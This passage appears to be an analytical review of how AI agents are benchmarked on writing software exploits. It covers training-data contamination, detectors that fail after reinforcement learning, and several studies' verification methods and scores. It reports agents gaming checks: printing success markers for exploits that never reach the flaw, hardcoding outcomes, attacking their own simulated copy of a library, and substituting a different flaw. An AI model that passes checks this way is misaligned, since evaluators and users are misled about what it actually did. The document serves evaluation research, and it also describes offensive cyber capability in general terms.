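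The mixture formula predicts roughly this, since leaking a share *m* of the answers should raise the score by *m*(1 − *u*), which is linear in *m*. With *m* at 20%, the measured gain of 0.08 to 0.11 corresponds to a *u* of about 0.45 to 0.6. The match is loose because F1 isn't a simple success rate, but it suggests that the formula is a reasonable approximation when a model has thoroughly learned the leaked items.

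Commercial models may learn leaked vulnerabilities less thoroughly than the models Evertz and colleagues tested, which trained on the leaked functions and their labels ten times. A large commercial model may see a web page about a CVE only in passing. Evertz and colleagues describe their measured effects as illustrative lower bounds, but the true effect of such incidental exposure could well be smaller. Remembering a yes-or-no label also gives a model the whole answer, whereas an exploit has many details that all have to be right, so a vague memory of one may not help much.

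A second experiment tested for memorisation in seven models trained by other organisations, four of them proprietary. For each of 100 code changes from PrimeVul, a collection of real flaws in C and C++ projects, the models received the project's name, the change's identifier and the first half of the developer's message, and had to complete the message. No model reconstructed any message, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as a match. The same test on 100 functions also found no matches. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,000 complete messages, in case its safety training was suppressing the memory, made no difference.

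Evertz and colleagues call this strong evidence against leakage in this case. It is good evidence that the models couldn't recite the material, but a model that can't reproduce a patch's wording could still have learned which function was faulty, which is enough to inflate its score. They also searched the web snapshots listed in the GPT-3 paper and found no pages from the relevant projects. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this is little evidence about the training data of later models.

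### Splitting the test by date

Comparing a model's results on flaws from before and after its training cutoff requires no access to its training data. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7. Their benchmark covers penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. It scores each stage separately across 12 purpose-built vulnerable systems. The table shows averages over the nine models. The scores for the first three stages measure agreement with human experts, and the last two are success rates.

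| Stage | Flaws published before the cutoff | Later or unpublished flaws | Models that did better on the earlier flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| Ruling out those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.45 | 0.31 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing an exploit that won't run | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 of 9 |

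Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had no consistent advantage on earlier flaws, and that exposure to public CVE information has a limited effect. But the averages hide that the models were much better at listing the earlier flaws and much worse at exploiting them. Memory is a poor explanation for the worse exploitation results, since reading about a flaw shouldn't make a model worse at writing an exploit for it.

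A better explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of weakness. The later group combines CVEs published after the cutoff with 83 weaknesses that are undisclosed or have no CVE record, including weak passwords and misconfigured servers. For Claude 3.7, the group has 96 entries, so only 13 are CVEs published after its cutoff. For that model, the comparison is therefore mostly between flaws that have a CVE record and weaknesses that don't.

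This would produce differences in both directions. At the listing stage, each model wrote a search plan and a web-search tool carried it out, so a flaw with a standard database entry was easier to find whether or not the model remembered it. At the exploit stage, the benchmark supplied the details of the weakness, and with those details a weak password is probably easier to exploit than a complicated CVE. The exploit results also seem to rest on very few cases, since several of the later-group scores are 0.43, 0.57 or 0.71, the rounded values of 3/7, 4/7 and 5/7.

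One of the 12 systems contained a genuine zero-day, and all nine models missed it at the listing stage. We would expect this if the models depended on public records, but it is only one flaw, and the search tool couldn't have found a record of it either.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, studied a different task, deciding which static-analysis warnings are false alarms. To test an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 on newer material, they chose five C and C++ projects with fixes from January to March 2026, 10 to 12 months after the model's known cutoff. They ran the CodeQL scanner on the versions just before the fixes and sampled 50 warnings. Two people reviewed these by hand and agreed that 22 were false alarms. The agent identified 21 of them and wrongly dismissed one real problem, for an F1 score of 95.5%. With a single plain prompt, the same model identified eight.

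Xiong and Zhang's description of this set as free of contamination is only partly right. The two raters made the labels for the study, so no model can have memorised them. But the scanner covered whole projects, not just the recent fixes, and much of the code behind the warnings may have been public for years. Many of the warnings also had little to do with exploitation. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms concerned variables that the scanner wrongly reported as unused, and an agent can settle such a case by searching for the variable's name.

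The same agent scored only 70.6% on a sample of warnings from real Java projects with older, public flaws. The two samples differ in programming language, kinds of warning and how people labelled them, as well as in date, so the lower score doesn't show that the agent does better on code it hasn't seen.

The ablations, which removed one of the agent's abilities at a time, are more convincing evidence against memory. When the agent could no longer follow the code into other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, and all 26 correct answers it lost became "unknown". A model repeating remembered answers wouldn't have needed the other files. Exploit benchmarks could use the same test by withholding information that the agent needs to work out the exploit but not to recall it. If the agent still succeeds, it probably remembered the answer.

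Xiong and Zhang also checked the OWASP Benchmark, the public set of 2,740 small Java programs they had used for their main comparison. They gave each model only the name of a test case, which is little more than a number, and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. These scores are at chance level. About 51.6% of the programs are vulnerable, so a model could match the best score by always answering "vulnerable".

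The result makes it unlikely that the models had memorised a list of names and answers. They may still recognise the code itself, which is a much stronger cue than a numbered file name. Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 agent transcripts for phrases such as "memorized" and found no claim of earlier exposure. This is weak evidence against memorisation, since a model can use a memory without mentioning it.

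### Novelty and difficulty

Even a clean split by date mixes the effects of novelty and difficulty. Later flaws may be harder, because people have already found the easy ones in well-known software. Or they may be easier, because a benchmark needs a working reproduction of each flaw, and soon after publication people have probably reproduced only the simple ones. These differences in difficulty could hide the effect of memory on a model's scores, or create a gap between the two groups that memory didn't cause.

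Comparing models with different training cutoffs can help separate memory from skill. In PentestEval, 123 CVEs became public between the cutoffs of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7, so only Claude's training data could have included them. Suppose an older model succeeds on 40% of the flaws published before both cutoffs and 30% of those published between them, while a newer model succeeds on 60% and 58%. If the older model does worse on the later flaws only because they are harder, the newer model's success rate should also fall by about 10 points. It falls by only two, so memory may account for the other eight. This assumes that harder flaws lower both models' success rates by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much stronger, but it is a weaker assumption than that old and new flaws are equally hard.

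Evaluators also rarely have enough new flaws to detect a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 40% at the usual significance level, they need nearly 400 flaws in each group. Cheng and colleagues' post-cutoff set of smart contract attacks has 12. If a model succeeded on six of those, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 21% to 79%. Finding no significant difference with a set this small is therefore weak evidence that memory doesn't matter.

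### Moving a flaw into different software

Evaluators can create new vulnerabilities instead of waiting for them to be discovered. *ZeroDayBench* (2026) transplants known flaws into different software and tests whether agents can find and patch them. No CVE record describes the transplanted flaw, and no public patch shows which line is faulty. An agent that remembers the original flaw still has to recognize the same mistake in a new place.

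Creating new flaws for the test leaves a model with less useful memory to draw on than renaming does. It also lets the evaluator choose the number and difficulty of the flaws, and avoids the long wait for flaws that postdate every model's training cutoff.

Transplanting a flaw into a new program introduces another way for memory to help. If the new host is a popular open-source program, the model may have trained on the correct version of the code and could notice a missing safety check because it remembers the original line. This would look like skill at finding flaws, but it wouldn't help with a real unknown flaw, which is usually present in every public copy of the program. Evaluators could test for this by transplanting the same flaw into both a famous program and a private one of similar size. A much higher success rate on the famous program would suggest that the models were comparing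 it with a remembered original.

Transplanted flaws are probably not typical either. A missing length check is easy to move to another program, but a flaw that depends on how five parts of a program interact is not. A benchmark made this way will therefore tend to consist of self-contained mistakes of familiar kinds. Success on it shows that a model can recognise a known kind of mistake in a new place, but is weaker evidence that it can recognise flaws specific to a program's design.

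### Why contamination detectors don't settle the question

Contamination detectors try to identify which tasks a model trained on, so that outsiders could drop those tasks and score the rest. Many rely on the fact that a model tends to assign higher probability to text it has seen before. The simplest detectors measure the probability the model assigns to a test item. Others compare that probability with a reference or check how it changes when the item is reworded.

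A company that offers a closed model only through its own servers often reveals few or none of the model's probabilities, and it rarely publishes the training data that the stronger methods need for comparison. Evertz and colleagues asked models to complete developers' messages. Tests like this need only the model's answers, but they detect only text the model remembers almost word for word.

Full access doesn't solve the problem for models trained to reason. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained open models on half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, then tried ten detectors on both halves. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a question used in training above one that wasn't, so 50% is no better than guessing. Immediately after Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the questions, several detectors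 that use only the model's own probabilities averaged about 73%. One that also assumes knowledge of the training data reached 89%.

The researchers then continued training with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Although they used clean data, the detectors that had worked became weaker, and more training weakened them further. The model still benefited from having seen the questions, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained through the same stages without the leak. The advantage had been about nine points before reinforcement learning, so more than half of it remained.

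Wang and colleagues trace the effect to a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can shift the model's probabilities. A method without this feature left seen and unseen questions as easy to tell apart as before, and adding the feature made detection harder again. After the training, the model's probabilities for the two groups were closer together, which removed the difference that detectors look for.

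They also contaminated models that could already reason well, as the final step of training. Scores rose sharply, and almost every detector did no better than guessing. The models also became more confident on unseen questions of the same type, so high confidence no longer identified the questions they had seen.

The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered maths and science questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to exploit development. But many current agents run on models trained with reinforcement learning, so there is little reason to expect detectors to do better on them.

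Security tests pose a further problem because much of the concern is about derivative contamination, where the model has read about the vulnerability but has never seen the test itself. A detector that examines the test's wording would then correctly find nothing. Even a perfect detector applied to the CVE record would show only that the model had read the record. It wouldn't show whether the model remembered enough to build the exploit, so it wouldn't give the value of *m*.

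### What researchers disclose

Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what developers and researchers report, yet none of the documents in Angulo and colleagues' audit addressed all five types of contamination. Evertz and colleagues found a similar lack of discussion in academic work from 2023 and 2024. Of the 72 papers they reviewed, 47 (65%) had, or probably had, a problem with leaked data. The problem affected all of the work in 15 papers and part of it in 5, and they marked the other 27 as "likely". Only 10 of the 47 papers discussed the problem.

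The 65% calls for caution because a "likely" label can rest on dates alone. The same review found no sign of memorization when it tested seven models on PrimeVul, which draws on well-known public projects. Models don't necessarily remember data that is online, so some of those 27 papers may have reported valid scores. None of the review's six subject groups specifically covers exploit writing. The low rate of discussion is harder to excuse, because checking whether test data predates a model's cutoff takes little effort when the developer states one.

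Model developers could separate remembered flaws from new ones much better than outsiders can, since they hold the training data. For each flaw in a test, they could search that data for the CVE number, the patch and any published exploit, and report a separate score for the flaws with no matches. The search would miss some paraphrases. Flaws that nobody wrote about may also be unusually obscure, so the comparison would still need a correction for difficulty. But outsiders would no longer have to guess how much of this material was in the training data.

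## Experiments on exploits that only appear to work

A model may write an exploit without any help from memory and still fail to use the flaw. If the exploit passes an automatic check anyway, a benchmark will count this false success as skill. Four research groups published experiments in 2025 and 2026 that help to show how often this happens. Their results differ widely, largely because the groups accepted different kinds of proof.

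### The PoC-Gym experiment

Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, built PoC-Gym, a system based on 20 known vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. They gave an agent the vulnerable version of each project and asked for one Java program that triggers the flaw. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

Before the agent starts, Sonnet 4 reads the CVE entry and the source code and writes a goal and a test for it, such as "this file should exist after the run". In half of the experiment, the agent also receives a path, which lists the steps by which outside data might reach a dangerous operation in the project. The CodeQL scanner proposes paths, a model helps pick up to five for each flaw, and the agent runs separately with each.

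PoC-Gym then compiles and runs the agent's program. To pass, the program must finish without an error and print an agreed success marker. If the agent had a path to a dangerous operation, the program must also reach that operation, which PoC-Gym confirms by recording the code that runs. If the program fails, the agent gets a short explanation and tries again. The instructions forbid printing the marker until the program has confirmed the exploit's effect, but the agent itself writes the code that confirms it.

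Gezgin and colleagues then compared the record of each successful run with the flaw's true location, which the benchmark's creators had worked out from the official patch.

| Model | Passed without a path | Of these, reached the true location | Passed with a path | Of these, reached the true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

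Without a path, 52 programs passed but only 22 reached the flaw's true location. With a path, 31 passed and 21 reached it, so false successes fell from 30 to 10. The agents with a path had more information and up to five runs per flaw, yet fewer of their programs passed, so the improvement probably came from the stricter check rather than from better exploits.

The smallest model produced the most passing exploits that never reached the flaw and the fewest that did. An evaluator who checked only for a clean exit and a success marker would have ranked it first.

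The paper reports that 44% of the successful exploits missed the true location. This appears to be the unweighted average of the six failure rates, so gpt-oss-20b's five passes with a path count as much as its 18 without one. Pooling the counts gives 40 out of 83, or 48%.

Of those 40 false successes, 22 came from seven flaws that no model reached in either condition. For RocketMQ, a messaging server, five of the six combinations of model and condition produced a passing program, but none of the five reached the flaw. Agreement between several models is therefore poor evidence that an exploit works.

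The check seems to have been easy to pass from the start, so repeated attempts don't seem to be the main reason for the false successes. In Sonnet 4's runs without a path, the false successes took an average of 3.6 attempts, while the programs that reached the true location took 5.5. Two of the false successes passed on the first attempt. The sample is small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

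A program can reach the right code without exploiting it, so Gezgin and colleagues also read the programs and judged 71.5% of them invalid. The abstract applies this figure to all programs, successful and failed, while the discussion applies it only to successful ones. The discussion is probably right, because the method section and the appendix describe reading programs that had passed. No whole number of the 83 passes gives 71.5%, so the figure presumably counts the runs for each path separately.

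The later workshop version, *POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026), reports that 65 candidates across 338 runs reached the true location, covering 12 of the 20 flaws. The 338 runs seem to include some that failed the check, so these numbers don't give a rate of false success.

### Four kinds of invalid exploit

Gezgin and colleagues describe four ways in which a program can report success without exploiting the flaw.

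In "bad validation", the program's own test doesn't show whether the attack worked. One program, written for the service framework Apache Dubbo, checked whether its attack had created a file but printed the success marker even if there was no file. According to a comment in the code, getting this far could count as a demonstration.

"Hardcoding" means that the program produces the expected outcome itself. Another program for Dubbo included its own script engine, named "FakeJS", and ran everything there instead of in the vulnerable software.

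In "simulating the library", the program attacks its own copy of the flaw. For example, the archive-unpacking library plexus-archiver can be tricked into writing files outside the intended folder. One program meant to exploit this contained its own unsafe unpacking routine and attacked that, without ever calling plexus-archiver.

"Non-malicious behaviour" means producing an exploit's effect by permitted means. The library plexus-utils runs system commands on request, and its flaw lets text that should be treated as data run as a command. One program asked the library to run a harmless command that creates a file, then reported success because the file existed, even though the program had not used the flaw.

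Reading the programs exposed more failures than comparing locations did, partly because of non-malicious behaviour. A permitted request can run the flawed code with harmless input, so it can reach the true location without exploiting anything. Plexus-utils and hutool were the only projects in which all six combinations of model and condition reached the true location, and the appendix includes an invalid exploit for each project.

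It is hard to tell whether these programs were honest mistakes or attempts to get past the check. The agents weren't hiding much, since the agent's comment in the plexus-archiver program describes the routine as a simulation of the vulnerable one. Anyone reading the code would notice this, but the check only looks for a marker.

The instructions may also have contributed. Agents were told to write small substitutes for missing components and to avoid networking, although the sample guidance for one type of web flaw called for an HTTP request. An agent that couldn't carry out the real attack under these rules could pass only by imitating it.

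### How early mistakes misled the agents

Some agents targeted the wrong flaw from the start. Of the model-written CVE descriptions, 25% were unrelated to the actual CVE, and 60% of those led to failed programs. If "failed" means that the check rejected the program, the other 40% led to programs that passed while targeting the wrong flaw.

The selected paths were worse, with 60% invalid. In hutool, a general-purpose Java library, the real flaw concerned unpacking archives, but one path went through code that lists the files inside Java packages. The agent followed this path and wrote a program that called the code with a suspicious file name. The program printed the success marker as soon as the call returned. It also printed the marker if the call failed with an error message that mentioned the file.

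A wrong path does more harm than a wrong hint because the check also relies on the path, and so shares the error it is supposed to catch. A program that attacked the real flaw could fail the check because it didn't reach the end of the path. The agent would then receive feedback that it had missed the expected location, which would push it further from the flaw.

One path for JeecgBoot, a web development platform, ran through the right part of the project but ended at a line that logs a suspected injection attempt. A program reached this line, and the paper presents the program as a successful exploit, but reaching the line suggests that the software had detected the attack. The program then assembled a database query as text and confirmed that the text contained the injected part. The paper's log does not show a database receiving the query.

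### What other studies accepted as proof

*FaultLine* (Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) set a higher standard. The researchers' agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tried to write tests for 100 known flaws in Java, C and C++ projects. Each test was meant to fail while the flaw was present and pass once it was fixed. The researchers counted a test only if it built, failed on the vulnerable version and reached a method that the official patch had changed. A person then had to confirm that the effect matched the type of flaw. For a flaw that lets outsiders run code, for example, the test had to make injected code run.

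Tests for 31 projects reached a patched method and passed every automatic check, but only 16 passed human review.

Nitin and colleagues use the scheduling library cron-utils to show why they needed the review. The library repeats a user's text in an error message, and another component can execute code contained in that message. A test could submit a harmless word and report the flaw if the message repeated it. This test would run the flawed method and give a different result after the fix, but it would never inject code.

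Gezgin and colleagues say that static analysis gave PoC-Gym a success rate 21% higher than FaultLine's, based on 8 successes against 5 in 14 shared projects. The difference is actually 21 percentage points, and it is weak evidence that static analysis helps. GPT-5 also reached the true location in 8 of the 14 projects without receiving a path. Four of FaultLine's nine failures were build failures, which may have had nothing to do with understanding the flaw. PoC-Gym's eight successes had only reached the right code, while FaultLine's own standard also includes human review.

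In *CVE-Genie*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid having a person review each exploit. Separate agents install the vulnerable software, write an exploit and write a script to verify it. The script runs the exploit and prints a code word, called a flag, if it finds a sign specific to that CVE. Critic agents look for faked installations, fake exploits and weak verification. The system reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

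In one case, the exploit targeted a flaw in the Python library sqlparse that makes it crash with a "RecursionError". The first verification script only checked whether that word appeared in the output, and any program could print it. After a critic objected, the revised script confirmed that the library was a vulnerable version and that the error came from the library's own code.

Ullah and colleagues measured the critics' effect by removing them and rerunning the system on 15 CVEs that it had reproduced consistently. Only 8 reproductions were correct, and the paper reports a 47% increase in false reproductions, which is consistent with the other 7 being false. A flag alone was therefore weak evidence. The verification script prints the flag, so getting one shows only that the exploit passed that script's tests.

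With the critics in place, the results look much better. Ullah and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen successes and found all 50 correct. A sample of this size can't rule out a false success rate of up to about 6%, but that is far below the rates in PoC-Gym. They also examined 50 reported failures and found that the system had rejected a correct exploit in 12 of them. If the same share holds for all 413 failures, the system rejected about 100 working exploits.

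In their audit, Ullah and colleagues used much the same criteria that they had written into the critics' instructions, so the audit and the critics could miss the same errors. The same model, OpenAI's o3, also both wrote and criticised the verification scripts. Outsiders can repeat the audit, because *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, links to the logs and scripts of the reproduction runs.

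In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for exploits of 100 known flaws in PHP web applications and ran the results by hand in private copies of the software. They counted a flaw as a success only if all three attempts produced a working exploit, which is much stricter than counting the best of several.

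| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the files it changed | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch and relevant functions picked out by the researchers | 38% | 54% |
| The same, with step-by-step prompts, examples and feedback | 68% | 72% |

Part of the rise from 8–34% to 68–72% came from the researchers tracing each flaw through the source code and giving the models the relevant functions, rather than from better prompting. The feedback in the last row was also partly manual. People judged whether the attack text had worked and ran the exploit to record how far it got. The highest figures therefore measure what a model could do with an expert's help, not what it could do alone.

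Human review also depends on the reviewers' standard for success. For database injection, Zhao and colleagues note that causing a syntax error in the query can count as success, even if the exploit reads or changes no data. A syntax error is reasonable evidence that outside text reached the query, but it doesn't show that the exploit could steal a password.

They also report that public databases accepted 23 of the new exploits. This is some independent confirmation, but it isn't conclusive because public exploit code is often invalid.

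### Which checks miss the least

The checks in these studies and in Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench can be ranked roughly from easiest to hardest to fool.

| Check | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit prints a success message | All four kinds of invalid exploit | Very little |
| A separate program observes a side effect, such as a new file | Hardcoding, simulation and permitted use | Exploits whose effect it can't observe |
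| The run reaches the flawed code | Permitted use, harmless input and effects faked after arrival | Exploits of the same flaw through code missing from the reference |
| The result changes on the patched version | Harmless symptoms of the flaw and reactions to unrelated changes between versions | Exploits that won't build or that end in an error on the patched version |
| The exploit returns a secret that the target protects | Secrets obtained through a leak or a different flaw | Exploits that crash the target or change data but reveal nothing |
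| A person reads the exploit and examines the result | Anything the reviewer overlooks | Exploits the reviewer misunderstands |

Comparing the vulnerable and fixed versions is a big improvement on recording which code ran. A permitted request normally works the same way before and after a fix, and so does a simulation that never touches the project, so the comparison catches both. Nitin and colleagues considered this check but left it out because it rejected some good tests. Some of these wouldn't build against the fixed version. With others, the fixed project detected the attack and raised an exception, so the test failed just as it would on a vulnerable version. ExploitBench gives the agent the patch, which should make such mismatches easier to avoid.

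Success is harder to fake when the check requires a protected secret, such as ExploitBench's random value. This check suits flaws that expose data or give control of a machine, but not flaws that only make a program stop. For those, CVE-Genie sometimes relied on thresholds, such as a run time of three seconds or 300 MB of memory, and the same exploit might pass on one computer and fail on another.

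Human review comes last because a person can judge whether the effect breaks a rule that the software's owner cares about. The automatic checks can't settle that for cron-utils or plexus-utils unless someone has first defined what counts as an attack. But people make mistakes too, especially when they have a lot to read. Zhao and colleagues spent about 121 hours validating some 2,900 exploits, or about two and a half minutes each. Review probably works best after a version comparison or a secret has removed most of the false claims.

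As the order also shows, the 71.5% applies only to programs that had passed one particular check, most of which relied on code written by the agent. It shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which language models write fake exploits. CVE-Genie used older models and had no false successes in its sample of 50, but it discarded many working exploits to achieve this.

### How far the results carry over

All four studies used models released in 2024 or 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The rate of false success may have risen or fallen. Without a path, about half of GPT-5's passing programs reached the true location, compared with 28% for gpt-oss-20b, so stronger models may produce a larger share of real exploits. They may also write imitations that are harder to recognise.

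The samples are also small. Sonnet 4 reached 8 flaws without a path and 9 with one, gaining four and losing three. Another set of runs could easily reverse this difference.

The models may have remembered some of the flaws from training. PoC-Gym's CVEs date from 2016 to 2023. Nitin and colleagues think their model had very likely seen several of the CVEs they used, though probably not the matching exploits. Zhao and colleagues tested for recall by giving the models only CVE numbers. The resulting exploits were for the wrong software and the wrong kind of flaw, but this is weak evidence against recall because a CVE number alone may not be enough to prompt it. CVE-Genie used CVEs published after its models' training cutoff, but 54% of its successes were for flaws that already had a public proof of concept, which the system could give to the agent.

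These experiments used only known vulnerabilities, and the better checks depend on that. An unknown vulnerability has no patch to compare against and no reference location. If an agent claims to have found one, evaluators can still test its exploit for a side effect or a protected secret, and a person can still read the exploit. But the checks that exposed most of the false successes in PoC-Gym and FaultLine would need somebody to have confirmed and located the vulnerability first.

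## Benchmark scores of current agents, and answers found during the test

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how well recent agents do at different parts of exploit development. In two of them, the evaluators run what the agent submits, but an agent can still score by remembering a published flaw or by finding the answer during the test.

### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. The benchmark therefore mainly tests the third stage of exploit development, turning a trigger into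 a useful effect.

To succeed, the exploit must retrieve a secret value that only unauthorised code can reach. A second agent, the judge, then reads the transcript and decides whether the exploit used the flaw given to the first agent.

| Model | Retrieved the secret | Also used the given flaw | Share of all 898 tasks | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
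| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

The main runs had standard defences switched off, including memory address randomisation. For the last column, the researchers switched the defences on and reran only the tasks each model had solved. The defences probably explain most of the drop, but some may be chance. Each task got one attempt, so an agent might have failed some of them the second time even if nothing had changed. Rerunning the solved tasks with the defences still off would have shown how many.

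Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, so the low scores may partly reflect flaws that no agent could exploit. Many of the flaws came from automated testing tools that report any memory error, and Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every one. Together, all their runs, including some that lasted six hours, solved 239 tasks. In the longer runs, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, so its score of 157 understates what it can do with more time.

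Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had classified the flaw as unexploitable. Other models exploited many more of the flaws, so some of these classifications were probably wrong, and an execution check can't detect this kind of error.

The scores also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues compared two judges, one using GPT-5.5 and one using Opus 4.6, with human labels for 58 runs that had retrieved the secret. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the humans on all 58 runs and the Opus 4.6 judge on 56. In both of its errors, the Opus 4.6 judge accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. The Mythos Preview runs, which the researchers carried out with Anthropic, used only this judge. In the sample, it accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used the wrong flaw, or about 7%. At that rate, it would have misjudged about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes, too few to change the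 ranking.

### Exploits that used a different flaw

GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret almost as often as Mythos Preview, but in 90 tasks it used a flaw other than the one it had been given, compared with 69 for Mythos Preview. In the transcripts, the agent had usually come across a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. Less often, it had decided the given flaw was useless and searched the program for another.

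Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that agents can discover vulnerabilities in realistic software without being told about them. The result is relevant evidence, but the tests use old versions of the software, which may contain other flaws published since, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may already know some of them. Telling discovery from memory would require comparing the 159 exploits with the public record. Any exploit of a flaw with no public record would be strong evidence that agents can discover vulnerabilities.

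The judge is also supposed to reject copies of public exploits. The human labels don't measure how well it does this, because the reviewers recorded only whether each exploit triggered the intended flaw. A copied exploit for the right flaw could pass unless something in the transcript showed that it was copied.

### Finding and triggering a flaw

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier stage of exploit development. Its 344 tasks use published flaws: 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser) and 137 in the Linux kernel. The agent is told which source files to examine, what type of flaw to look for and what type of error to expect. It has 90 minutes to find the flaw and write a proof of concept that triggers it, but doesn't have to build a full exploit.

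GPT-5.5 solved 201 tasks, or 58%. It did much better on the kernel (77%) than on V8 (48%) or SpiderMonkey (44%). GPT-5.4 solved 39% of all tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 31%, while the best of three open models, GLM-5, solved only 13 tasks. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 tasks. Among the runs it finished, it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on all three targets, but those tasks were probably easier. OpenAI has since tested newer models on the benchmark, including GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.5's score may no longer be the highest.

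The researchers' work on grading is useful evidence about false success. They ran each submission on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software, and a language model then compared the results with the details of the intended flaw. They also worked out what two simpler rules would have counted as successes, treating their manual review as correct. The table shows totals for all six models.

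| Grading rule | Successes counted | Counted wrongly | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The submission crashes the vulnerable version | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| It crashes the vulnerable version and runs cleanly on the fixed one | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| A language model judges the results from all three versions | 455 | 4 | 13 |

Under the crash-only rule, a fifth of the apparent successes came from some other problem in the software, well below PoC-Gym's rate of about half. The tasks and checks differ too much for the lower rate to show that models have improved, and false successes still occur.

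Comparing the vulnerable and fixed versions removed three-quarters of the false successes but also 44% of the real ones. In some cases the fixed version still crashed because of a related flaw, and in others it stopped with a harmless error. GPT-5.5 lost 56 of its 106 kernel successes this way. Benchmarks that use this comparison may therefore underestimate the strongest agents.

Some submissions also crashed the latest version, which already had the fix for the intended flaw. These crashes led Lee and colleagues to two new flaws in V8 and one in SpiderMonkey that someone else had already reported. Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of the V8 flaws. The agents can't have recalled the two new flaws from a published record, but two finds in nearly 4,000 submissions are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed in a deliberate search.

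### Judging whether a flaw matters

Software projects reuse many outside libraries, and a flaw in a library affects a project only if an attacker can reach the faulty part through that project. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell if a project is affected, using 75 cases that pair projects with known library flaws. The agents write no exploit that could be run to check their answers, so their scores depend on agreement with labels from five people experienced in software engineering and security, who spent about half an hour on each case.

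The labels mark 22 of the 75 cases as affected. An agent that always answered "not affected" would be right 71% of the time, which makes GPT-5.5's 89% accuracy, the highest in the test, less impressive. GPT-5.5 missed 27% of the affected cases, and 11% of its "affected" answers were wrong. Opus 4.6 missed only 12%, but 24% of its "affected" answers were wrong.

Those wrong answers are hallucinations of the third kind, in which a model wrongly calls a real bug exploitable. Few studies measure this kind directly. Both models still did far better than two standard scanners, OSV-Scanner and Trivy, whose warnings were right only 27% and 26% of the time, no better than picking cases at random.

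The agents also had to say why a project was unaffected, for example because it never calls the faulty function. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell to 78% when the reason had to match too. Shi and colleagues reviewed five mismatches of the same type and found that GPT-5.5's reason was also defensible in four.

The small number of affected cases makes comparisons between similar scores unreliable. Opus 4.6 has an F1 score of 82% and GPT-5.5 has 80%, but GPT-5.5's score varied by about eight points between runs.

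### What these scores leave open

| | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro | VEX-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Source files to examine, and the types of flaw and error | A project and the CVE number of a library flaw |
| What it must produce | An exploit that retrieves a secret | A proof of concept that triggers the flaw | A judgement and a reason |
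| Where the flaws come from | Automated testing, vulnerability databases and bug reports | Browser bug reports, security advisories and kernel reports | Proposed library updates in popular GitHub projects |
| Controls on looking up answers | Network closed except for installing software and build tools | Offline reruns of OpenAI's models on the kernel tasks | Version history removed and labels kept private, but web open |
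| Best score | Mythos Preview, 157 of 898 | GPT-5.5, 201 of 344 | GPT-5.5, 89% accuracy |

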